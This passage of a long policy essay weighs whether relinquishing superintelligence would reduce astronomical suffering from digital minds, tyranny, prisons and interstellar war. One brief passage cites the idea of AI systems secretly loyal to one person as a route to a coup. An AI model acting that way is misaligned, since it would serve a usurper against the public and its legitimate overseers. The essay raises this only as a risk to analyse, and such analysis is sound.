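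People can feel pain without suffering. Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, recognise a pinprick as painful but don't mind it. If anyone knew why some pain involves suffering and some doesn't, developers could give machines warning signals that don't make them suffer. Until then, developers can't tell a harmless training method from a cruel one, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't give them a reason to find out.

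### Living neural tissue

Some companies compute with real neurons. In 2022 researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs and several universities reported that they had grown about 800,000 human and mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and taught them to play a simple version of the video game Pong. The electrodes told the cells where the ball was. The cells received a predictable signal when they hit the ball and random noise when they missed, and their rallies grew longer. Cortical Labs began selling a commercial version of the system in 2025.

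The dish contained nearly six times as many neurons as a fly's brain, but they grew in a flat layer without the organisation of a brain. Growing larger pieces is hard because the cells in the middle die without blood vessels to feed them. The tissue lives for months at best, and nobody can copy what one dish has learned into another. A human brain's worth of neurons would fill more than 100,000 such dishes.

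These limits make neural tissue a poor candidate for astronomical suffering, since the main danger of software is that it can be copied easily. Tissue would not strictly be a digital mind, but it still matters because it is the only one of the four routes that biological essentialists must take seriously, and because restrictions on AI models or chips might not apply to it.

### How many minds could one data centre run?

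The number of emulations that a computer can run at once is its speed divided by the speed that each one needs. In 2024 the AI company xAI assembled Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. The roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008 put the requirement for a human brain anywhere between 10^15 and 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much biological detail matters. At the low estimate:

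10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 minds

At the high estimate, ten billion clusters like Colossus would be necessary to run one mind.

Each emulation also has to fit into memory. The chips in Colossus have about 80 gigabytes each, or 8 petabytes in total. The roadmap's storage estimates range from 5 × 10^15 bits (0.6 petabytes) to about 10^28 bits. For an intermediate case, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory.

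| What the cluster runs | Minds by processing speed | Minds by memory |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, lowest estimate | 100,000 | 13 |
| Human brain, at the cost per neuron of a mouse model | 300 to 4,000 | 3 to 6 |
| Human brain, highest estimate | One ten-billionth | Less than one hundred-billionth |
| Mouse brain | About 1 million | 4,000 to 8,000 |

Limited memory lowers the most optimistic estimate from 100,000 minds to 13. Copies of one person might share some stored data, which would allow more of them. Moving the data is also slow. A chip of this kind needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, while a typical simulation updates every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. A program that had to read the whole memory at each step would therefore run about 240 times slower than a brain. Programs that update a synapse only when a signal arrives could avoid much of this slowdown.

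Even at the low estimate, a trillion minds would need 10^27 operations a second, or ten million clusters like Colossus. At one chip per mind and about 700 watts per chip, they would use roughly 35 times as much power as humanity does now. Better hardware will change these numbers. If engineers matched the brain's 20 watts, a trillion minds would use about as much power as humanity does now.

A trillion digital minds would still be far too few to produce astronomical suffering. By the calculations above, 10^14 digital minds with human-sized brains would need 5 to 50 million years to match the suffering in Earth's history, even when each is weighted by its number of neurons, so a trillion would need 500 million to 5 billion years. Running them faster would not change this, because a mind that lives ten days in one uses ten times the computing power. Unless digital minds can suffer far more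 intensely than people, digital suffering would become astronomical only if people built computers in space on an enormous scale.

### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They asked when somebody would create a digital mind, which they defined as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They counted only minds whose capacity to benefit or be harmed was at least roughly that of a typical person, so an emulated mouse would probably not qualify. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no particular expertise.

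The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will create one. The median probabilities were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Most respondents expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system, although they thought brain simulations were more likely to be capable of experience.

Caviola and Saad acknowledge that people who find the subject important were more likely to take part. That could matter a lot, because estimates differed widely between groups. For 2040, the researchers on digital minds gave a median of 50.5% and the forecasters only 15%. Seven forecasters are too few to prove anything, but they specialize in prediction and have less at stake in this topic.

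How much the forecasts apply to relinquishment depends largely on whether they assume advanced AI. The survey's questions about dates did not mention that assumption, but many respondents based their answers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable work. Some respondents thought AGI would make digital minds much easier to create. The median estimate of the chance that a digital mind would arrive before AGI was 27.5%.

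Nobody asked the experts about a world without AGI, so that figure does not estimate the chance of digital minds in one. The chance could be higher, because researchers would have centuries to succeed by other means, or lower, because a ban might also stop the machine-learning systems that respondents expected to become the first digital minds.

The survey's most dramatic forecast depends even more on AI. Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and asked how soon afterward digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a given number of people. The median answers were five years for a billion people and ten years for a trillion. One reason was that whoever trained the first such mind would already own enough chips to run many copies. An emulation of a brain that took decades to map might not spread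 so fast. A minority expected much slower growth, and the average time to reach a trillion was nearly 500 years, excluding those who answered "never".

Respondents did not agree on whether these lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good.

### Would digital workers be miserable?

Emulated people would probably have jobs, since an employer could copy the best accountant in the world a million times. With so many copies competing for work, wages would fall towards the cost of the hardware. Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), largely agree on this but differ on how the workers would feel.

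Bostrom fears that competition would select the most productive minds regardless of how they felt, and that these minds might be unhappy. If an anxious copy of a digital mind did 1% more work than a cheerful one, employers who used the anxious copy could undercut those who didn't. People evolved to feel pleasure and to rest because both helped their ancestors survive, but in a market for editable minds, neither might be useful. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that unhappy minds would outcompete happy ones.

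Hanson expects that most emulations would be content. Employers would copy perhaps a few hundred of the most productive people alive, and he thinks these would tend to be people who love their work. Emulations wouldn't need to be hungry, ill or cold, and a pleasant virtual office would cost almost nothing. He also points out that happier workers tend to be more productive. Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi (2015) found some experimental support for this: people who had just watched a comedy clip were about 12% more productive at adding up numbers.

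That experiment compared ordinary people in slightly different moods. Bostrom worries about the most productive mind that engineers could make by editing a brain, and the experiment can't show which mind that would be. The closest precedent, the fast-growing meat chicken, is discouraging. Many of these birds are so heavy that they can hardly walk, because the price of meat doesn't reflect their pain. Unlike chickens, emulated people could tell others how they felt and refuse to work, but somebody could edit them so that they no longer did.

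Even if Hanson is right about nearly everyone, the rest could suffer on an astronomical scale. If 1% of 10^23 digital minds around the Sun were miserable, in about 40,000 years they would experience a thousand times as much suffering as there has been in Earth's history.

Ben West's 2017 essay *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* gives a more general reason for hope. West thinks that people are "not evil, just lazy", and that they cause suffering when it saves them effort, as it does on factory farms. The most efficient ways of doing things don't seem to involve suffering, so he expects people to abandon cruel methods as technology improves, and he expects preventing any remaining suffering to become cheap.

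West's argument works better for meat than for digital minds. Making meat without animals would mean no animal suffered for it, but if Bostrom is right about anxious workers, the option that takes the least effort with digital minds would cause suffering. People also have to recognise suffering before they will make even a small effort to stop it. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the worst combination would be conscious AI systems that society believed to be unconscious. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could be harmed.

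### When emulations add up to superintelligence

A single emulated engineer is no more intelligent than the original. But if the hardware allowed it, a company could run a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed and get a million years of work done in one year. Bostrom counts a mind that is merely very fast, or a very large and well-organised group of minds, as a form of superintelligence. The group would far exceed the best human at nearly all cognitive tasks, even though none of its members did.

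It is uncertain whether a court would agree, since large companies already outperform any individual and nobody calls them superintelligent. But a regulator who wanted a lasting ban would find it hard to ignore such a group, because its members could also do AI research, and a million years of that research might be enough to build a superintelligence of the ordinary kind. Hanson guesses that the age of emulations might last only one or two calendar years before something else replaced it.

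A ban meant to last for centuries would therefore have to limit how fast emulated people could run and how many could work together, or prohibit them altogether. As a side effect, this would remove most of the emulated workforce that worries Bostrom. It would also leave space to biological settlers, who might take farms and wildlife with them.

Even a strict ban would not need to cover minds that are not dangerous. Emulated mice, sentient game characters, models of depressed patients and simple learning systems could never overpower a state or design a better AI, however many of them there were. People could run them without a superintelligence's help, but the suffering would be astronomical only if somebody wanted a great many of them. Suppose a civilisation of 10^16 people settled around the Sun and each person kept a thousand sentient game animals running. If those animals suffered as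 much as wild ones, their total suffering over four million years would be a thousand times the suffering in Earth's history. This would require sentient software, a rich civilisation and people who stayed indifferent to the animals for millions of years, but it would not require any mind more capable than a person.

### Which limits would reduce digital suffering

Limits on how much computing a company may use to train one model are meant to stop models from becoming too capable, and they would do little to prevent people from creating digital minds that suffer. An emulation gets its abilities from a scanned brain instead of a long training run, and a small learning system that felt pain would need far less computing than any such limit allows. The limits could even free chips for other uses, including running digital minds.

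A limit on total computing power would apply to every kind of digital mind, because all of them need processors and memory. It would work whichever theory of consciousness was right, and nobody would have to identify the sentient programs. It would also restrict weather forecasts, medical research and everything else people do with computers, which would make it hard to keep in place for long. Registering chips without reducing their number would help only if inspectors also checked what the chips were running.

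The risk also depends on chip design. Hala Point, a machine that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has over a billion artificial neurons that compute only when signals arrive. About 75 such machines would have as many neurons as a human brain. Hardware of this type could make emulation much cheaper, and if integrated information theory is right, it might be able to suffer where an ordinary processor could not. A rule based on operations per second might not cover this hardware, because such chips do more with fewer operations.

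The most direct approach is to restrict digital minds themselves. Fernandez and colleagues advise against intentionally building conscious AI and recommend research on how to detect consciousness. That advice would cover human emulations made to be conscious, but not sentience that arose by accident. Caviola and Saad's respondents were divided on whether digital minds would be created deliberately or as by-products.

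Those respondents leaned slightly in favour of a moratorium on digital minds until 2040. Supporters thought it would give people time to prepare. Opponents worried that people would then create the first digital minds in a world where more was at stake. If chips kept getting cheaper during the moratorium, people could make far more copies of the first sentient program in its first year than they could today. People could adopt a moratorium on digital minds without banning superintelligence, or vice versa.

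## Could tyranny or war cause suffering on this scale without superintelligence?

Farm animals, wildlife and digital workers could suffer on an astronomical scale because nobody cares enough to prevent it. Tyrants and armies also cause suffering on purpose, and did so long before computers existed. But a tyranny would become an s-risk only if it lasted long enough, ruled enough sentient beings, and had a reason to make many of them suffer severely.

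### What a cruel regime would need

A regime with more subjects would need less time to cause suffering on this scale. The table shows how long a regime would take to cause a thousand times the suffering in Earth's history, if each victim suffered a hundred times as much as an average wild vertebrate. The factor of a hundred is a guess.

| Subjects | 1% are victims | All are victims |
|---|---|---|
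| 10^10 people on Earth | 4,000 trillion years | 40 trillion years |
| 10^16 people around the Sun | 4 billion years | 40 million years |
| 2 × 10^19 people around the Sun | 2 million years | 20,000 years |
| 10^23 digital minds around the Sun | 400 years | 4 years |

A tyranny over the people of Earth could never reach the threshold, because the planet won't stay habitable for long enough. A regime that tortured 10^14 digital minds on Earth could reach it in 50 to 500 million years if each mind counted in proportion to its number of neurons. The other routes all require a civilisation that has spread through the solar system.

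Past totalitarian states caused far less suffering than this. They killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, according to *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 book chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan. If each of those people had suffered for ten years at the intensity assumed in the table, the total would be two or three trillionths of the suffering in Earth's history. Nazi rule lasted less than thirteen years and Soviet rule about 74, and neither covered the whole Earth.

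These states did have reasons to cause suffering. Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and that most of it was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A regime that could do this with drugs or genetic selection might have little use for terror. Gottlieb imagines a future in which rulers gradually abolish art, science and play, and later generations never learn what they have lost. That would be a terrible waste, but not an s-risk, because people wouldn't have to suffer much. Animals might still suffer a lot, since censors could protect factory farms from criticism for as long as they protected the government.

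No single regime would have to last for the whole time in the table. The total would be the same if tyrannies kept rising and falling in different settlements, as long as 1% of all people were victims at any moment. A lasting regime matters mainly because it could keep the share of victims high when people would otherwise have overthrown the tyrant.

### Why totalitarian states have ended

In a summary of his chapter for Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. He thinks the answer depends mainly on succession. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Hitler had no successor to moderate his rule, but foreign armies destroyed it.

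Successors tend to be milder partly because of how the first leaders came to power. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a book-club discussion of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Caplan suggests that revolutions select for bloodthirsty risk-takers who believe in the cause. The people who later rise through an established bureaucracy have different talents and often believe in the cause less.

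Contact with other countries weakens that faith further. Rivals can end a totalitarian regime without invading it, because the regime has to learn from freer countries or fall dangerously behind. Learning from them exposes its future leaders to foreign ideas and wealth. If it isolates those leaders instead, they may stay loyal while the country grows weaker.

North Korea is a partial exception. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, longer than the Soviet Communist Party did, and has passed power from father to son twice. A ruler can train a son and trust him more than an ambitious general. A reader in the Econlib discussion doubts that this works for long, because a son may not inherit his father's talent for brutality and a family offers few candidates. The state has depended heavily on China, so it doesn't show how a regime would fare without outside support.

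A world government could remove the outside rivals and most of the foreign influence. No foreign army could liberate its subjects, and its future leaders would have no richer country to envy. New technology could also solve the problem of succession. If doctors could stop a dictator from ageing, he might not need a successor for centuries, and genetic screening could help a ruling party choose recruits who were unlikely to rebel.

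Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, a figure he repeated for Econlib (2008). In the chapter, he also put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one. Cheap genetic screening for personality would raise his estimate to 10% under extensive government regulation, but lower it to 3% if parents were free to choose. These are one economist's guesses, based on a handful of regimes, but they show how much his worry depends on world government, and none of the scenarios requires superintelligence.

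### What AI surveillance already changes

Like Caplan, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the end of past totalitarian regimes to foreign defeat or succession. *Stable totalitarianism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, adds resistance, the threat against which surveillance matters most. Hanson (2021) argues in *Will tech help totalitarians?* that governments fall when enough people with military power coordinate a rebellion. A government can prevent this by controlling schools and news, placing spies everywhere, and watching its own officials even more closely than the public.

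Spying on a whole population used to take a lot of people. In 1989 East Germany had roughly 90,000 full-time secret police and at least 170,000 informers to watch 16 million inhabitants. Software can do much of that work by reading messages, recognising faces and summarising conversations.

Some officials are trying to use general-purpose models in this way. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers, by comparing travel bookings with police records. The request shows that someone wanted to build such a system, but not that anyone has built it.

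People in democracies also worry about this possibility. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. One company's refusal gives limited protection, because a government can use another supplier's models or ones that anyone can download.

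AI can already make it easier to detect resistance. It may also slow the loss of belief in a regime, since censors can block more foreign news and propagandists can answer doubters individually. It helps with succession only by exposing disloyal candidates, and leaders will still grow old. Regimes also still face foreign armies and the example of more prosperous countries. East Germany's government fell despite its informers, after Hungary opened its border and the Soviet Union declined to send tanks.

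AI could also help someone take power in the first place. The LessWrong post *Here Are The Pathways* lists AI systems secretly or openly loyal to one person among the ways to stage a coup. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If machines did most of their work, a ruler would need fewer willing people. A ban on superintelligence might not prevent this, because guarding a prison or reading mail doesn't take a mind much better than a human's.

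### How long could a regime last without advanced AI?

*Lock-in* is a state of the world that, once entered, lasts for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the main argument that lock-in is possible. It argues that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

A regime would first have to preserve its goals. Computers can store copies of a file in many places and compare them to correct errors, so a founding document could survive almost indefinitely. The regime would then need a way to interpret the document in situations its writers never imagined. Human judges reinterpret constitutions as their values change, but an AGI or an emulation of a founder's brain could give the same judgement a million years later.

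The regime would also have to carry out those decisions. AGI officials and soldiers wouldn't age or want power for their children, and if one drifted from its original goals, the others could restore it from a saved copy. If the regime already controlled nearly all economic and military power, only a natural catastrophe or aliens could then end it.

DiGiovanni cites this work when he lists lock-in among the dangers that AI may create. But Finnveden and his colleagues' argument depends on AGI, which does not have to be superintelligent. If a ban on superintelligence allowed digital minds as capable as people, nearly all of the argument would still apply. For example, a dictator could have his own brain emulated and fill his guard with copies of his most loyal officer.

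Without human-level digital minds, people could still preserve the founding document perfectly. They could also use a present-day language model trained on the founder's writings to decide new cases, and a saved copy of the model wouldn't change over time. The weak point is that armed people would have to keep obeying its rulings.

Repeated successions make it hard for a regime to last a thousand years or more. If rulers hold power for 25 years on average, a thousand years includes 40 successions. A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each one has a 1.5% chance of lasting the thousand years. At 99%, it has a 67% chance. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of failure at each succession could be no more than about 1 in 58,000. If rulers lived long enough to hold power for a thousand years each, that risk could still be no more than about 1 in 1,400.

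Without advanced AI, a cruel regime might last for centuries or even a few millennia, but probably not for millions of years. Judging by the table, centuries or millennia would be too short for an s-risk if the regime's subjects were biological people, but long enough if they were digital minds. A regime with digital minds would also have the means to keep its ruler alive. Because human-level digital minds could provide both the victims and the lasting government, they matter much more to this danger than surveillance or life extension.

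### Malevolent leaders

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that the character of whoever holds power could matter enormously. They define malevolence as a combination of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends), and they think Hitler, Stalin and Mao had many of these traits. Such people are more likely to seek power and to use it cruelly.

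Psychologists have found that the four traits tend to occur together and are partly heritable. The best evidence that some people want to cause suffering for its own sake comes from experiments on sadism. Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2013) let volunteers blast an innocent opponent with noise, which did only trivial harm. People who scored high on sadism were willing to do this even when they first had to complete a boring task to earn the chance.

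The evidence that such people rise to the top is weaker. Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare (2010) assessed 203 managers and professionals and found that about 4% scored as psychopaths, compared with roughly 1% of the general population. The companies had chosen these people for management training, so they weren't a random sample. A later review by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) found only a weak link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. But these studies cover ordinary organisations, and ruthlessness probably helps people gain power much more in a civil war than in an office.

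A sadistic ruler who enjoys watching people suffer might not want astronomical numbers of victims, because he can watch only so many. Narcissism or a lack of empathy could do more damage. A narcissistic ruler may treat criticism as treason across an entire civilisation, and one without empathy will not spend anything to improve his workers' lives.

Althaus and Baumann recommend research on tests for malevolence that people can't cheat, because a skilled manipulator can easily fake answers on a questionnaire. They also favour political institutions that make it harder for one person to take control. Both measures would remain useful after relinquishment, since neither depends on superintelligence.

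### Retribution

People can also cause terrible suffering because they think the victims deserve it. Baumann distinguishes this from sadism and gives the extraordinarily cruel punishments of past and present penal systems as examples. A judge who orders such a punishment may be kind at home and take no pleasure in it. Tests for malevolence would therefore miss many of the people responsible. A democracy could also adopt such punishments if its voters wanted them.

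Death now limits how long anyone can be punished. Life extension would remove that limit for biological prisoners, and a digital prisoner could experience a thousand years of punishment in one calendar year if the hardware ran fast enough. A mass murderer could then serve a separate lifetime in prison for each victim, as some people think he deserves.

About 11 million people are in prison today, or roughly 0.14% of the world's population. If the same share of 2 × 10^19 people suffered at the intensity assumed in the table, their suffering would reach the threshold in about 14 million years. With 10^23 digital minds, it would take about 3,000 years. Most prisons today cause far less intense suffering than that. Several countries have also made their prisons much more humane over the past two centuries, so the calculation describes a civilisation that had reversed this trend.

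Retribution could harm more people if it targeted groups as well as individuals. Baumann notes that hatred of another religion, ethnic group or ideology can become a desire to harm the other side as much as possible. Unlike a sadist's pleasure, this desire grows with the number of enemies.

### Would a permanent ban need global control?

Any ban on superintelligence would have to apply everywhere, because a single successful project could defeat its purpose. Some people fear that this would require a world government. Caplan warns on Econlib that turning to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could lead to totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving abroad, as people can under a bad national government.

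Bostrom suggests that if some future technology let small groups destroy civilisation, only worldwide preventive policing might stop them. His most extreme example is a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. He presents the idea as a possibility to think through and acknowledges how badly governments could abuse it. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay on risk factors argues that much of his analysis also applies to s-risks, since weak policing could leave cruel people free to act.

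Supporters of a ban can reply that enforcing it would mean watching machines instead of people. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The chips in a cluster like Colossus draw about 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company or a satellite. Chips also wear out, so a government that controls new production would eventually control most of those in use.

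Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement in 2025 that takes this approach. It would require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the rule would affect few households. Nobody would have to wear a monitoring collar, but inspectors would have to visit data centres and factories, as they already visit nuclear plants.

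This reply is convincing for the next decade or two, but less so for a ban that must last for centuries. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that training a superintelligence would now take 10^27 operations, which Colossus could perform in about four months. If the requirement halved 20 times, a single chip could train one in 11 days. That would take 20 years at one halving a year, or 200 years at one a decade.

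A ban would slow such progress because fewer people would work on it, and physics presumably sets some limit on how far it can go. But regulators couldn't count on progress reaching that limit in time. The institute's draft already restricts some AI research as well as chips. Enforcing a ban on research means finding out what people read, write and discuss, which is much closer to what Caplan fears.

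Nuclear arms control is a mixed precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. Most countries have accepted inspections for decades without becoming tyrannies or joining a world government. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world can live with a few extra nuclear powers, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would fail the first time somebody evaded it. Governments that took the ban seriously might therefore keep asking for more power to enforce it.

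Going by Caplan's estimates, if enforcing a ban raised the chance of a single world government by ten percentage points, it would raise the chance of a world totalitarian government by roughly 2.5 points. A treaty limited to chips might add much less. A tyranny on Earth would not be an s-risk unless it acquired astronomical numbers of subjects, and a world government could also prevent cruelty in the settlements it controlled. The ban's enforcers would be especially tempted to keep people from leaving the solar system, because inspectors couldn't follow them. That would take away a great deal of freedom, but it would also limit how much suffering anyone could cause.

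### The argument that settlements would fight

The philosopher Émile Torres, who then wrote as Phil Torres, argued in a 2018 article that settling space would produce catastrophic wars. Settlers in different places would change their bodies, technology and beliefs until they had little in common. They would live too far apart for any government to police them all, so each settlement would have to protect itself. If weapons favoured the attacker, even peaceful settlements would have reason to strike first, because they could be destroyed if they waited.

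The reasoning goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who thought people without a common ruler would live in constant fear of one another. John Danaher's essay *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that "every second of delayed colonization" is immensely desirable, and that a longer delay is better. No step in the argument requires superintelligence, and banning it might give settlements more time to grow apart.

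Distance seems to rule out a single government ruling many stars. Gottlieb cites an analysis by Kevin Kohler of the Roman, Mongol, Russian and British empires, which suggests that a government can function if messages take up to about three months each way and armies up to about six. Mars is well within those limits, but even the nearest star is far outside them. One government could plausibly control most of the solar system, though sending troops to the outer planets would require much faster ships than we have now.

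The political scientist Daniel Deudney also expects settlement to lead to war, among other dangers. Technology that deflects asteroids from Earth could also direct them towards it. Settlers might abandon restraints on dangerous technology, create unforeseen hazards, or fall under totalitarian rule. Totalitarian rule seems plausible on a small scale even without advanced technology, since whoever controls a habitat's air supply controls everyone inside. Gottlieb thinks strict policing will probably be the default in early settlements.

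Marko Kovic (2021) considers settlements that go wrong as well as war. In one of his examples, ten billion people on Earth live about as well as people do now, two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after terraforming failed, and 500,000 on Mars suffer from muscle and bone disease and radiation damage. That would be a disaster, but two billion sick people are too few for an s-risk, even if this lasted a billion years.

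### Replies to the war argument

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, his reply to Torres, Ćirković accepts that planners should consider suffering risks but calls the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". In his later essay, he mocks Torres's talk of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, which he says nobody could realistically build. He also objects that people today should not judge descendants thousands of years from now by current political standards.

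The objection to superweapons is reasonable but doesn't resolve much, because a few fast projectiles could destroy a settlement. A one-tonne projectile at a tenth of the speed of light would carry as much energy as about 100 million tonnes of TNT, twice the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. The objection about judging our descendants is stronger against Kovic's worry about politically "reactionary" colonies than against a concern about torture, because people will presumably still not want to be tortured.

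Whether interstellar weapons would favour the attacker depends partly on their speed. A projectile travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 42 years to arrive from the nearest star. Defenders who saw the launch would have about 38 years to prepare. At 99% of light speed, they would have about two weeks. Slow interstellar weapons might therefore be easier to stop than missiles on Earth, at least if the defenders detect the launch.

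Settlers around different stars would also have less to fight over. Each system has its own energy and raw materials, and shipping seized materials home would take more effort than mining them locally. This doesn't refute Torres's argument, which depends only on fear. But it removes the most common reasons for conquest, and a settlement that mainly wanted to be left alone might prefer hiding or building defences to attacking.

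Gottlieb replies to Deudney that the dangers of settling space should be compared with those of staying on Earth. Defences spread through the solar system could reach a natural asteroid sooner, which might offset the danger of people redirecting one. He thinks people will probably modify their bodies whether or not they leave. He also doubts that settlers would drop restraints on superintelligence, because it would threaten them wherever they lived. In any case, he expects somebody to build it before or during settlement.

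That last reply is weaker after relinquishment. Even if people on Earth had kept a ban on superintelligence for centuries, a distant settlement might well think its own experts could build it safely, or fear that its neighbours were already trying. The loss of restraint that concerns Deudney would then be one of the main ways the ban could fail.

Torres's remedy, delay, has its own problem. Ćirković asks how long a delay would be enough, and nobody has a good answer.

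### When war becomes prolonged suffering

Most of Torres's argument in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018) concerns death. Torres concludes that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. That would be a catastrophe, but as Gottlieb points out, a sudden and complete extinction involves no great suffering for the people who die.

War could become an s-risk only if somebody kept the victims alive, because even slow deaths would fall short of the threshold. If a war killed all 2 × 10^19 people around the Sun, and each spent a month dying at the intensity assumed in the table, the total would be about 0.4% of the suffering in Earth's history. The war would also end the farms, prisons and other cruelties that might otherwise have gone on for millions of years.

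Captivity can cause suffering on this scale. Gottlieb gives the example of aliens who enslave humanity instead of killing it and force people to work in near-constant pain. Human conquerors have done similar things, and captivity can long outlast the fighting. The Soviet Union released its last German prisoners of war in 1955 and 1956, a decade after Germany surrendered. They were useful first as labour and then as bargaining chips. In a civilisation with good machines, captives would be worth little as labourers, so a conqueror would need another reason to keep them alive, such as revenge.

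Wartime threats, which Baumann lists, could also cause suffering on this scale. A settlement that holds a trillion digital minds might threaten to torture them unless its neighbour disarms. If the neighbour refused, the settlement would have to back down or carry out the threat to protect its reputation. People often misjudge each other's resolve, and messages that take years to arrive would make misunderstandings harder to correct.

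Such threats work best against people who care about the victims. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay notes that more compassion might therefore increase suffering that people inflict on purpose, even though it should reduce suffering that comes from indifference. A settlement could protect itself by genuinely committing never to yield to such threats and making that clear in advance.

The threatened suffering would also have to be large enough to reach the threshold. A trillion minds, each suffering a hundred times as much as a wild animal, would take 400 billion years to reach it, and 10^23 such minds would take four years. Only a party that already controlled much of a star's energy could make a threat on that scale, and it would have to continue the torture long after the torture had stopped serving any purpose. An attacker strong enough to destroy the settlement could end the suffering,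 but only by killing the victims.

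## Would forgoing superintelligence also remove a means of preventing suffering?

Cruel farms, prisons and wars in space could go on for millions of years if nobody had the power to stop them everywhere. A superintelligence might have that power, so forgoing superintelligence could remove a way to stop astronomical suffering as well as a cause of it. Sotala and Gloor distinguish between suffering outcomes that a superintelligence could cause and those it could prevent.

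Besides creating worker programs that suffer and simulated minds, a superintelligence could cause a "flawed realization", in which it gets human values mostly right but makes a mistake that ruins the result. The same suffering could occur with or without a superintelligence. People might torture sentient game characters because no superintelligence existed to stop them, or because one existed but its makers had told it to give everyone a galaxy and never interfere.

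The argument that superintelligence could prevent suffering starts from the claim that competition can produce outcomes nobody wants. A singleton could prevent those outcomes because it would have no competitors, and a superintelligence is the most likely way to get a singleton. The superintelligence would also need good values to reduce suffering this way.

### Does competition lead to suffering?

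Sotala and Gloor borrow an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which nearly everyone would gain if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first. Assadi gives a historical example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, a result most people would probably not have chosen.

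*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways that competition between uploaded minds could go wrong. The minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until no conscious being was left, or the winners might be conscious minds that did nothing but monotonous work. Only the second outcome could be an s-risk, since a world without consciousness contains no suffering. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, and he sees no strong reason for or against assuming that competition would favour them.

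Competition is fairly weak at present. For example, many governments restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi notes that nuclear power is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. But once economic growth reaches its limits, population growth could push people back towards subsistence, and they could no longer make choices that leave them less competitive.

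*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander's pessimism depends on people being completely selfish, and that kindness could win if they were only 95% selfish. That is plausible for humans, who inherit much the same feelings in every generation, but less reassuring for digital minds, because employers could edit out the unselfish 5%. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double within days, so a ban that covered digital minds would prevent the fastest kind of competition and reduce the need for superintelligence as a remedy.

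### Would it take a singleton to stop it?

Assadi names three things that could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements between states, or defences so good that each community could ignore its rivals. If competition is certain to decide the future without them, the chance that it does is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose each has a 30% chance of existing if those listed before it don't. Then the chance that all three are missing is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

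Agreements sometimes work without a ruler to enforce them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Governments have likewise agreed to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

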